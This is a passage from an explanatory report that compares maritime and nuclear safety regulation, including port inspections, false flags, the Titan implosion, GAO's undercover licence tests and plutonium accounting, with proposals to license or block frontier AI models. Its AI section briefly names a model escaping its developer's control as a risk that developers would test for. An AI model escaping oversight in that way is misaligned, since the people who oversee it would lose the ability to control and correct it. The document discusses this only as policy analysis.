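The owner still chooses the society and pays it, but switching societies no longer hides a ship's faults so easily, and a society now has more to lose by overlooking them. ITOPF, which advises shipowners and insurers on spills, counted an average of about eight large tanker spills a year in the 1990s, three in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The reforms probably contributed to the decline, though the number had been falling since the 1970s and double hulls were already replacing single ones.

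### Inspection in port

A country has little authority over a foreign ship passing its coast, but much more over one that enters its ports. In 1982, four years after the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground in Brittany, fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate their inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). It now has 27 members, according to a Paris MoU press release (2026). Eight other regional arrangements cover most of the world's remaining coasts, and the US Coast Guard runs its own inspection program.

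IMO's *Port State Control* describes port inspections as a "second line of defence" behind the flag state. Inspectors give "no more favourable treatment" to ships from countries that have not joined a treaty, so an owner gains no advantage in port by registering a ship in one.

Inspectors can't examine every ship on every visit, so they choose ships by risk. A shared database called THETIS classes each ship as high, standard or low risk and recalculates the result every night, according to Paris MoU's *Ship Risk Profile*. The calculation uses the ship's age and type, its flag, its classification society and its own inspection history. It also uses the record of the company that manages the ship, so a bad inspection of one ship can bring forward the next inspection of another in the same fleet. A high-risk ship is due for inspection five to six months after the last one, a standard-risk ship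 after 10 to 12 months and a low-risk ship after 24 to 36, according to Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*. Ports must inspect a ship once that period has run out, and they may inspect it sooner if they have a specific concern.

Inspectors start with the ship's certificates. They look further if they have clear grounds to think that the ship doesn't match its papers or that the crew don't know essential procedures. They detain a ship if its condition endangers the people on board or threatens unreasonable harm to the sea. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Port State Control Detentions* (2026) lists typical causes, such as missing equipment, serious deterioration and too few qualified crew. Filing an appeal does not release the ship. The Bahamas requires the company to find the root cause within 30 days, and after three justified detentions in two years it may remove the ship from its register,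 though the owner can then look for a less demanding flag.

In 2025, Paris MoU inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections and found faults in 9,879 of them. Fire safety was the most common problem. Inspectors detained ships 688 times, or in 4.18% of inspections, and banned 19 ships from the region's ports, according to Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). The detention rate was 2.99% in 2019, and the Paris MoU sees the rise as a possible sign of falling standards. But the rate was about 3.9% in 2016 and 2017, and it does not measure the condition of the whole fleet because inspectors concentrate on risky ships.

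The Paris MoU also ranks flags over three years. It takes 7% as the tolerable detention rate, p, and puts a flag with N inspections on its white list if detentions are fewer than about:

Np − 0.5 − 1.645√(Np(1 − p))

A flag goes on the black list if its detentions exceed the same expression with the last two terms added instead of subtracted. Flags in between go on the grey list. The margin allows for chance, so that one unlucky inspection doesn't put a small registry on the black list.

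| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Sierra Leone | 172 | 10 | 5.8% | Grey |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Sierra Leone did slightly better than Panama but had too few inspections to prove it. Panama and Liberia, which register large numbers of foreign-owned ships, are both on the white list, partly because the 7% yardstick is well above the average rate. The very poor results come from small registries.

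The differences between classification societies are even greater. Inspectors held the Norwegian society DNV responsible for faults that led to detention in 26 of 18,350 inspections, against six of 106 for the Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping. Some of the gap may reflect the age of the ships each society accepts. Still, competition has not made all the largest societies careless, and public rankings help cargo owners and insurers avoid the worst ones.

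### False flags and ships that stay out of port

Port inspection covers only ships that come into port. The Paris MoU warned in the same annual report of substandard ships that pass through its members' waters without calling at a port. Many belong to the shadow fleet, mostly old tankers that carry oil for Russia, Iran and other countries under sanctions. Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* cites an estimate by the data company Windward that the fleet had more than 2,100 vessels in early 2026.

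Some of these ships have no genuine flag. In the year to April 2026, IMO recorded 529 ships falsely flying a country's flag, according to PortCalls' *IMO Legal Committee approves new ship registration guidelines*. The shipping news site Infomarine reports that 356 of them also had no classification society. Nearly 40 countries discovered that someone had used their flags without permission, according to Global Trade. Windward counted 290 tankers broadcasting fraudulent flags at the end of March 2026, and 88% of them had links to Western sanctions.

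IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* describes a simple fraud in which a company sets up a convincing website, claims to be a country's official registry and sells certificates. Ships also transmit false identities and positions. IMO can mark a ship as falsely flagged in its public database once the country concerned denies having registered it, but this may not matter to operators who trade only with buyers willing to deal with such ships.

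No flag state oversees such a ship, but the ship may become easier to board. Under the law of the sea, a warship may stop a vessel if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it has no nationality. In September 2025, French forces boarded the *Boracay*, a sanctioned tanker with a claimed registration in Benin. It sailed on within days. Detaining a rusty tanker for longer raises questions about who will maintain it and who will pay if it leaks.

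In April 2026, IMO's Legal Committee approved guidelines to help registries verify owners and documents. The guidelines are voluntary, and Professional Mariner's *New IMO guidelines target ships flying false flags* points out that no binding international framework governs ship registration. The next month, the Paris MoU agreed to develop guidance for its inspectors on suspected false papers, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris tackles fraudulent certificates*. Both measures depend on registries or inspectors being willing to check.

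### Designs the rules did not foresee

SOLAS contains many exact requirements that an unusual ship may be unable to meet. Its "alternative design" provisions let a flag state approve the ship anyway if the designers show that it is at least as safe as the rules intend.

Under IMO's guidelines, the designers first list each rule the ship would break and work out what that rule is for. They agree with the flag state on measurable criteria, such as how long an escape route must stay free of smoke. They then identify what could go wrong, and use calculations or tests to compare the new design with one that follows the rules. If the flag state accepts the analysis, it notifies IMO, and the ship carries the documentation on board. If anyone later changes the assumptions or operating limits behind the approval, the designers must repeat the analysis.

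Cruise lines have used this kind of reasoning for very large ships. The lifeboats on *Oasis of the Seas*, which entered service in 2009, hold 370 people each, although the normal limit is 150. Norwegian authorities approved the *Hydra*, a ferry that runs on liquid hydrogen, in a similar way, because IMO's code for gas-fuelled ships had detailed rules only for natural gas.

The method needs something to compare the new design with. Engineers can ask whether a lifeboat for 370 people is as safe as several smaller ones because they know a good deal about the smaller ones. Nobody has an accepted, measured level of safety for an AI model that can help with biology or hacking, so "as safe as the existing rules" would mean little for such a model. The maritime method also depends on the competence of the flag state, because its approval is meant to hold in foreign ports. Türk Loydu, the Turkish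 classification society, reports that IMO has reminded port inspectors that they should generally accept such approvals.

Ships without a crew raise this problem in almost every chapter of the rules. IMO began reviewing its treaties for such ships in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), and in May 2026 it adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled ships. Until then, flag states had relied on experimental approvals and their own arrangements, the maritime news site gCaptain reports. The code has applied to cargo ships since 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory.

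IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* describes the code for autonomous ships as goal-based. The goal is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, and autonomous ships must still comply with SOLAS. The master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even from ashore, according to PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances*.

IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary code before it writes a binding one. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), a working group is due to plan that phase in December 2026. IMO would then adopt a mandatory code by July 2030, and the code would enter into force in January 2032. That would be 14 years after the review began, which gCaptain considers fast for shipping. A slow start does little harm while few crewless ships exist, but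 a voluntary period would be riskier for a technology that spreads in months.

### The Titan submersible

The alternative-design route helps only if the designer applies for approval. OceanGate, an American company, built the submersible *Titan* to take paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its hull was largely carbon fibre, an unusual material for a crewed vessel at that depth. In June 2023 the *Titan* imploded on a dive in the North Atlantic, killing all five people aboard, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting it.

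No country had registered the *Titan* and no society had classed it. In 2018, more than 30 specialists signed a letter urging OceanGate to follow a classification society's procedure. OceanGate answered such criticism in a 2019 blog post, arguing that most accidents at sea come from operators' mistakes, which classification doesn't prevent, and that explaining every innovation to outsiders would slow the company down. The first point is partly true, as IACS's own disclaimer suggests, but the *Titan*'s hull was the sort of thing that classification does examine.

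The US Coast Guard released its final report in August 2025, after a two-year investigation, and made 17 safety recommendations (U.S. Coast Guard, *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). According to the shipping news agency PortNews, the investigators judged the deaths preventable and named inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection as the main causes. The company had heard a loud bang from the hull at the end of a dive in July 2022, and its sensors then showed a change in how the hull responded to pressure. It did not investigate properly and left the *Titan* in winter storage, where exposure to the weather probably weakened it further. It resumed diving the next year.

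Deliso (2025), in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*, notes that people had repeatedly warned Rush of the danger. Rush was in the submersible himself, so he had more to lose than any fine or lawsuit could have taken from him, but he still wasn't careful. Shavell's model would not have predicted this, because it assumes that firms estimate their own risks correctly.

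OceanGate also took advantage of gaps between regulators. It called its customers "mission specialists" and launched from a Canadian ship in international waters. Cruising World's *Coast Guard* reports that the investigators criticised the inconsistent use of the label "oceanographic research vessel" for craft like the *Titan* and recommended mandatory registration with the Coast Guard, reviews of dive plans and wider international standards. Jason Neubauer, who chaired the investigation, called for stronger oversight but also for clear options for operators trying new concepts. SOLAS gives designers of unconventional ships such an option, but most of its requirements apply only to cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage and ships carrying more than 12 passengers, and the *Titan* had room for five people.

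## How nuclear material is licensed, packaged and accounted for

A company needs permission before it receives plutonium or a strong caesium source, whereas OceanGate could buy carbon fibre and build the *Titan*'s hull without asking any government. Nuclear regulators mostly approve the holder of the material, while aviation authorities approve a design. The approval allows a named organisation to keep a specified material, up to a set amount, at a particular place and for a particular use. Nuclear regulators also approve the stronger containers used to transport material, and international inspectors check that nobody has diverted material that could be used in a bomb.

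### Who needs a licence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) covers nuclear materials in three parts of its regulations. Part 30 covers byproduct material, mostly radioactive substances that reactors and accelerators produce, such as the caesium-137 in industrial gauges. Part 40 covers natural and depleted uranium, and thorium. Part 70 covers special nuclear material, which the NRC's *Draft OMB Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 70* defines as plutonium and uranium enriched in uranium-233 or uranium-235. These materials can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. By September 2024, 39 states had taken over much of the licensing from the NRC, though not for nuclear power plants or for imports and exports.

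Applicants include hospitals, universities, factories and oil-drilling contractors. Under *General requirements for issuance of specific licenses* (2012), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC approves a Part 30 application if the law authorises the purpose, the equipment and premises are adequate to protect health, and the applicant has the training and experience to use the material safely. Some uses have extra requirements. FindLaw's later copy of the same section adds that the NRC "will issue" the licence once it finds that the application complies. An applicant that meets the requirements is therefore entitled to approval, as an aircraft manufacturer is.

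A licensee must have its licence amended before it can hold more material or use it for a different purpose. It may pass material on only to someone licensed to receive it, so every seller has to check its buyer's licence. A licence to hold caesium does not cover the next owner, unlike the approval of a 737, which applies whichever airline ends up with the aircraft.

A large university, which may have dozens of laboratories using radioactive materials, can apply for a licence of broad scope that lets it approve its own projects. For the largest type of broad-scope licence, the rules in the eCFR require experience with such material and internal controls on management, record keeping and material accounting. The NRC delegates approval much as the FAA delegates to Boeing, but only to organisations with a track record.

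For small quantities, the regulations often grant a general licence, which takes effect without an application. Under Part 40, for example, a business or university may hold up to 1.5 kg of uranium and thorium in forms that could disperse, and may receive up to 7 kg a year. People can use some products without a licence. The federal exemptions listed by the North Dakota Department of Environmental Quality include smoke detectors, self-luminous products that contain tritium, and capsules for a medical breath test. The company that makes the smoke detectors still needs a licence. Inspecting millions of homes would be impractical, so the NRC controls the product at the factory.

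### How duties rise with quantity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites, sorts radioactive sources into five categories by comparing the amount of material with the smallest amount that could permanently injure someone who handled it. The US duties in the table come from *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material.

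| Category | Amount, as a multiple of the least that could cause permanent injury | Main US security duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | At least 1,000 for category 1; 10 to 1,000 for category 2 | Background checks on staff with unescorted access, continuous monitoring for intruders, national tracking of each source, and a check of the buyer's licence with the regulator or its database |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | Secure storage, or constant surveillance when out of storage; the seller may rely on a copy of the buyer's licence |
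| 4 and 5 | Below 1 | The same as for category 3 |

Bomb materials have a separate scale. The strictest tier begins at a "formula quantity", which a site reaches when the following sum comes to 5,000 grams:

uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)

An applicant that wants at least two kilograms of plutonium or five kilograms of uranium-235 for use outside a reactor must submit a physical security plan, according to the eCFR. The uranium-235 counts only if it makes up at least 20% of the uranium. The plan must list the tests, inspections and audits that will show whether the protection works. Lighter duties apply to smaller amounts, down to 15 grams of plutonium.

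Any threshold based on quantity gives people a reason to divide their material into amounts below it. GAO found in 2014 that some oil and gas contractors kept several category 3 sources in one storage area. The sources added up to category 1 or 2, but the NRC counted them separately because each was in its own locked container. The NRC later reviewed its definition of when sources count together and left it unchanged.

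### Three undercover tests

GAO has tried three times to obtain radioactive material under false pretences. In October 2006 its investigators applied to the NRC, in the name of a bogus business, for a licence to buy gauges containing caesium-137 and americium-241, according to Government Executive's *Undercover officials get license to buy dirty bomb materials* (2007). They got a genuine licence, and had to leave their Washington office only to send and collect mail. GAO's *Nuclear Security* reports that they learned everything they needed to know from the NRC's website and a course for radiation safety officers. They then altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity, and suppliers agreed to sell them a dangerous amount. In June 2007 the NRC issued new screening criteria to help its examiners decide when to visit or meet an unknown applicant.

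In its second test, reported in 2016, GAO set up three fictitious companies and leased vacant space for each. The controls worked in two cases. In the third, the investigators got a licence, altered it and secured commitments to buy enough category 3 amounts to make up a category 2 quantity. The NRC responded in 2019 with stricter guidance for site visits.

GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes a third test, in which investigators forged a licence rather than applying for one. They sent copies to two American vendors, and both shipped a category 3 quantity of radioactive material. The investigators inspected the parcels on arrival and refused delivery, so the material never left the control of the shipper or vendor. A foreign vendor instead contacted the state regulator to check the licence. The state discovered the forgery, and the FBI soon contacted GAO. No US rule required the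 vendor to check, and it lost a sale by doing so.

GAO recommended requiring every seller of category 3 material to verify the buyer's licence with the regulator. In December 2022, NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft rule that would have required this. The commissioners split two to two in March 2024, with the fifth seat vacant, and the rule lapsed. The NRC had no plans to revive it when GAO published its report in September 2024.

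GAO made too few attempts to show how often the controls fail, and it did not try to buy category 1 or 2 quantities directly, because sellers must verify those licences. But the NRC's fixes after the first two tests focused on screening applicants, which does not stop someone who never applies for a licence.

Part of the disagreement is about which harms should count. The NRC sets its security rules to prevent prompt deaths and severe health effects from radiation, which a dirty bomb would probably not cause. GAO also counts evacuation, clean-up and lost business. In 2019 contractors in Seattle accidentally released a small amount of caesium, well below the category 3 threshold, and the release cost about $156 million. Sandia National Laboratories has estimated the damage from a dirty bomb at $24 billion to $30 billion.

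GAO estimates that tracking all category 3 sources and licences would cost about $27 million over ten years. On the lower damage figure, tracking would be worth the cost if it reduced the chance of one such attack during the decade by about one in 900. The NRC considers an attack unlikely and thinks the risk does not justify the cost. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability, but a phone call to a regulator before each sale would cost little, so the case against requiring one looks weak.

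### Dropping, burning and sinking the package

Lorries carry radioactive material on public roads, past people with no training. A licence does little to protect those people, so the package has to provide most of the protection. The IAEA's *Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material* (2025) specifies stronger packages for more dangerous contents. IAEA standards do not bind governments, but most write them into national law.

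Type A packages carry modest amounts of radioactive material, such as medical supplies, and must survive rough handling. Type B packages carry much more, including spent reactor fuel, and must survive a severe accident. Type C packages are for carrying highly radioactive material by air. The IAEA introduced them in 1996, according to a fact sheet from the World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry body (WNTI, 2021).

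| Test | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 1.2 m, or as little as 0.3 m for heavy packages | 9 m | 9 m; a separate specimen must hit the target at 90 m per second |
| Puncture | A 6 kg bar falls 1 m onto the package | The package falls 1 m onto a steel bar 15 cm thick | The package falls 3 m onto a tapered steel probe, or the probe falls onto a light package |
| Crushing | At least five times the package's maximum weight, for 24 hours | For certain light packages, a 500 kg steel plate falls 9 m onto the package instead of the 9 m drop | A 500 kg steel plate falls 9 m onto the package |
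| Fire | None | 30 minutes at 800°C | 60 minutes at 800°C |
| Water | An hour of spray like heavy rain | 15 m deep for 8 hours; also 200 m for an hour if the contents are extremely radioactive | 200 m deep for an hour |

The tests are severe partly because of their order. Testers drop a Type B specimen in the way that does the most damage, then burn the same specimen without repairing it. They must choose the sequence of drops that leaves it most vulnerable to the fire. Afterwards, the package may leak no more radioactive material in a week than a Type A package is allowed to carry, and the radiation a metre away must stay below a fixed limit.

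A package dropped from 9 m hits the target at only about 48 km/h, but it absorbs nearly all the energy because the target must be so rigid that making it any harder would not significantly increase the damage. In a real lorry crash, the vehicle and the ground would absorb some of the energy. The Type C impact is faster, at 324 km/h, but still much slower than an airliner's cruising speed.

Applicants may submit calculations instead of test results, as aircraft manufacturers often do. But the IAEA describes an accident that the package must withstand, rather than asking applicants to show that a failure is rarer than one in a billion. Two laboratories in different countries can therefore run the same test and compare results, but the results won't show how often a worse accident might happen.

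According to WNTI, an IAEA conference in 2003 concluded that in decades of transport, no accident in transit had caused serious consequences from radioactivity. This finding covers only accidents. The tests do not simulate an attack with explosives, and the IAEA leaves guards and routes to other rules.

### When one country's approval is enough

The number of governments that must approve a package depends on its design and contents. Unilateral approval means that only the country where the design originates has to approve it. Multilateral approval means that every country the package travels through or into must approve it too.

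| Package or material | Approval of the design |
|---|---|
| Type A without fissile material | None; the sender keeps evidence of compliance and shows it on request |
| Type B(U) and Type C without fissile material | Unilateral, with an exception for some material that resists dispersal |
| Sealed or solid material that meets the "special form" tests | Unilateral |
| Type B(M) | Multilateral |
| Most packages for fissile material | Multilateral |

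The U and M in Type B(U) and Type B(M) stand for unilateral and multilateral approval. A Type B(M) design departs from some of the standard requirements, and the applicant must list the departures, propose precautions to make up for them, and state the range of temperatures and other conditions they have assumed. A package that is safe in a Finnish winter may not be safe in a Saudi summer, so it is reasonable for each country on the route to decide whether to approve it. Fissile material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, adds the risk of a chain reaction if water gets in or packages are too close together.

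Some shipments need their own approval in addition to approval of the package design. If a shipment can't meet the rules, every country on the route must agree to a special arrangement that is at least as safe overall. A country can endorse the original certificate instead of repeating the whole analysis.

Unilateral approval also stops being enough as standards change. The IAEA took four years to produce the 2025 edition of its standard, according to WNTI's *SSR-6 (Rev. 2)* (2025). Owners may keep using packages built to a design approved under the 2018 edition, but after 2035 that design will need multilateral approval and nobody may start making new packages to it. This compromise is useful for any system of recognition, because countries accept one another's approvals while the standard is recent, then regain the right to refuse without forcing anyone to scrap equipment immediately.

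### Counting plutonium

The NRC guards mainly against thieves and terrorists, while the IAEA's inspectors have to consider that a government might divert its own material. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agree to declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA verify the declarations through inspections known as safeguards. A country does not need the IAEA's permission to build a plant, and inspectors cannot seize anything. The inspections aim to detect a diversion early enough for other governments to respond, and to deter one by making discovery likely.

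The IAEA bases this work on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% uranium-235). The figures allow for losses in manufacture, but they are not especially cautious, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

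How soon inspectors need to detect a loss depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. The goal is to detect a loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. The limit is three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, because the fuel is dangerous to handle and needs chemical processing, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

Plant operators measure what comes in and what goes out, and periodically take stock. They and the inspectors then work out the material unaccounted for:

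opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no losses, the answer would be zero. In practice it never is, because material sticks to pipes, goes out with waste, and is hard to measure in solution. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about what Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate, and measures it with an error of 1%:

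8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg = 10 significant quantities

Enough plutonium for ten bombs could be missing while the accounts still balanced within the margin of error. If 80 kg is one standard deviation and inspectors accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, about 260 kg would have to disappear before they had a 95% chance of noticing it from the accounts alone.

In 2003 Japan reported that its smaller plant at Tokai was 206 kg short after about 25 years of operation. Officials later attributed most of the gap to waste and radioactive decay.

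Taking stock more often helps, because a monthly balance at the larger plant would cover about 670 kg, and a 1% error in that is less than one significant quantity. But somebody who took 2 kg a month would stay within the error each time and have 24 kg by the end of the year. And if the error comes from a badly calibrated instrument, the monthly errors will all be in the same direction and add up to the original 80 kg.

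Inspectors check the plant itself as well as the accounts. They compare its layout with the drawings during construction, seal containers, and install cameras where material could leave. At large reprocessing plants, instruments measure the material continuously and inspectors may be present around the clock. Anyone diverting material would have to get past the cameras as well as falsify the accounts.

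None of this helps with a plant that inspectors don't know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The IAEA then developed the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which countries give inspectors more information and access to more places. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust for traces of enrichment or plutonium.

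### Why the material can be controlled

These controls depend on the difficulty of making weapons material, which does not occur in usable form in nature. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and enriching uranium enough for a bomb takes a large plant, usually with thousands of centrifuges. Making plutonium takes a reactor, then a heavily shielded plant to separate it from the spent fuel. Few organisations can afford such facilities, which are also hard to hide, so inspectors can start counting the material near where it is produced. Radioactive sources are more common, and the NRC has to track them across hospitals and building sites.

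Radiation also makes nuclear material easier to detect. In October 2023, Houston police with radiation detectors found four radioactive sources that someone had improperly discarded in a scrapyard. Highly enriched uranium emits little radiation and shielding can hide it, but a border guard with the right equipment has some chance of detecting it.

Most importantly, nobody can copy plutonium. If a thief takes 8 kg, the plant has 8 kg less, and anyone who wants a second bomb must find another supply. The specialised chips used to train AI models are also countable physical objects, but a model's weights are not. A thief can copy the weights without removing the originals, so a stocktake would find nothing missing.

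## Proposals to approve AI models before release

A stocktake can't detect copied weights, so proposals to approve AI models focus on the developer, which a government can find before any copies exist. The proposals differ mainly on whether the developer needs permission before training or only before release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares its plan with aircraft certification but would let a developer go ahead unless someone stops it.

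### From licences to a power to block

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggested that governments might license the wide deployment of frontier models, and perhaps their development too. Several of them worked at AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023, and suggested it only for models that might cause large-scale harm.

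Under this scheme, the developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it does what people intend, and outside experts check the work. A model with no severe risks needs no special restrictions. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer keeps the weights from high-risk parties and monitors for problems, for perhaps 12 months. If a model has both safe and very dangerous uses, the developer checks who its customers are and limits fine-tuning. If the developer isn't confident enough that it can reduce a severe risk, it doesn't deploy the model and considers deleting it. A developer could publish weights freely only if the model has no severe risks, because it can't choose who downloads them.

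*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's procedure into a sequence of steps for any model that a company plans to train with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that no model had reached when the report came out. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration must approve each step from planning to release. To get permission to train, the developer submits the model's design, its training data, its security measures and a forecast of how well the model will perform at several points during training. The agency can refuse if it can't verify the reasoning behind the forecast. During training, the developer and the agency agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passes, the agency sets the conditions for deploying it.

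In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He had supported laws that made developers disclose their safety tests, but now argued that governments should treat frontier models like aeroplanes and block or reverse the release of any that fail high safety standards. Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework alongside the essay. The framework applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it publicly.

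Under this framework, a developer would not need approval before releasing a model, unlike an aircraft manufacturer. A government agency could step in if the developer had not produced the required reports, if the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. This combines compulsory testing with withdrawal regulation, which is weaker than the approval Amodei's comparison suggests. It still goes further than a plan OpenAI published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator can't block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

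Anthropic later turned the framework into a draft bill and confirmed on 16 October 2026 that it was circulating the draft in Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term danger of damage above $1 billion, or of death or serious injury to over 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model.

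The figures come from Californian law. In June, Anthropic had recommended following that law. But the June framework defined catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", while the draft reportedly requires the danger to be imminent. If a model could help a novice make a pathogen after a year's work, the risk might be grave without being imminent. Automated research is also no longer a ground for blocking a model.

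Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that, under the draft, no other federal agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. Developers could pay their evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result. In June Anthropic had suggested pooled funding and random assignment of evaluators, to stop companies shopping for a lenient one. A flat fee isn't enough to prevent this, because developers could still switch evaluators, as shipowners can switch classification societies. The Straits Times reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill.

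| | Anderljung and colleagues | *Certified Safe* | Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Wide deployment of a frontier model, perhaps its development | Training and deployment of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP from large developers | Frontier models from the largest developers |
| Threshold | Safety standards that experts would have to write | Requirements agreed for each model | No significant risk of catastrophe in four areas | No imminent risk of the stated harms |
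| Evidence | Developer's tests and outside scrutiny | Forecasts before training, then agreed experiments | Developer's reports and a published outside review | Developer's tests and periodic outside evaluation |
| Who decides | A licensing authority | A new federal agency, with an expert board | An agency, or a court at its request | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| Powers after release | New restrictions, penalties, loss of the licence | Monitoring and recall | Fines, a ban on new releases, limits on access | Suspension of the model |

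Anthropic's framework has no separate rules for open-weight models, and limits on access would not work on a model that people had already downloaded. A small developer that gave its weights away might also earn and spend too little for the framework to cover it.

### Carpenter and Ezell's objections

Many early proposals took the FDA as their example. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) list the conditions that make drug approval work and doubt that frontier AI meets them. Their objections are also worth testing against aviation and nuclear practice, because regulators in those fields have faced some of the same problems.

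A regulator has to know what it is approving. A drug is a particular molecule, so the FDA can pool evidence from thousands of patients who took it. An AI model changes when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools, and it is unclear how much change makes it a new model. A regulator may therefore learn little about a new version from evidence about the previous one.

Major changes to a certified aircraft need a supplemental certificate. People can argue about where to draw the line, as the 737 MAX shows, but few firms can alter an airliner, and the FAA can ground any that lack approval. The same rule could work for a closed model, because its developer controls every version, but it would fail for an open-weight model that thousands of people can fine-tune at home. Nuclear regulators largely avoid this problem by licensing the holder of the material. A licence for an AI developer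 could similarly cover its staff and security without defining each model, but it would not bind the people who downloaded the weights.

Carpenter and Ezell are more worried that nobody can put probabilities on the worst harms. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, and they know how to measure it and what it leads to. With AI, there may be dangers that nobody has imagined. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial institutions ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

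Aviation and nuclear regulators manage with less knowledge of probabilities than this objection implies. The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours rests partly on a guess about how many such failures are possible, and the ban on single points of failure doesn't depend on probabilities. The IAEA requires a package to survive a fall and a fire, regardless of how often lorries crash. A regulator can therefore approve something without knowing the chance of disaster, provided it knows roughly which disasters to prepare for. Engineers learned which ones from decades of accidents. An AI regulator could require models to withstand a fixed set of attacks, but would have much less reason to think the set was complete.

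AI risks may also spread. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, whereas a model might help someone start an epidemic in a country whose government never approved it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common minimum standards matter far more for AI than for medicines. Aviation offers little guidance, since one crash doesn't cause another. Nuclear material is a closer comparison because terrorists could use plutonium stolen in one country to attack another. Governments responded by controlling who may possess such material and agreeing to international inspections. The danger of spread is therefore mainly a reason to control AI earlier and more uniformly, and it is a stronger objection to the FDA's methods than to approval in general.

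Enforcement is hard even with drugs. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nobody watches AI developers nearly as closely. But drug companies behave well partly because they will need the FDA's approval for their next product, and frontier developers would have the same incentive.

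Carpenter and Ezell don't think any of this proves that approval is impossible. A 1906 law let the US government remove drugs from the market, but it could not block them in advance until 1938. Lighter AI rules might teach regulators in a similar way. But they admit that gradual learning has a flaw, since the most severe harms may be hard to recover from.

### Delay, obsolete rules and incumbents

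*Certified Safe* estimates that developers release a new generation of models every one to two years. If a review took six to ten months, as the FDA's review of a new drug does, it could take up much of a model's useful life. Meanwhile, the public would go without some benefits, including help fixing software flaws. Supporters can reply that an agency could do much of its work while the developer was still building the model, as the FAA does with aircraft. That would require a large expert staff, which governments don't yet have.

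Amodei himself makes a good case against writing detailed rules too early. He writes that if a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, it will very likely spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that hardly matter and miss some of the biggest risks. The figure is presumably a guess, but he says Anthropic has seen this happen repeatedly with its own voluntary policy. Such mistakes would be harder to correct in a law, because Congress takes much longer to rewrite a law than a company takes to rewrite its policy.

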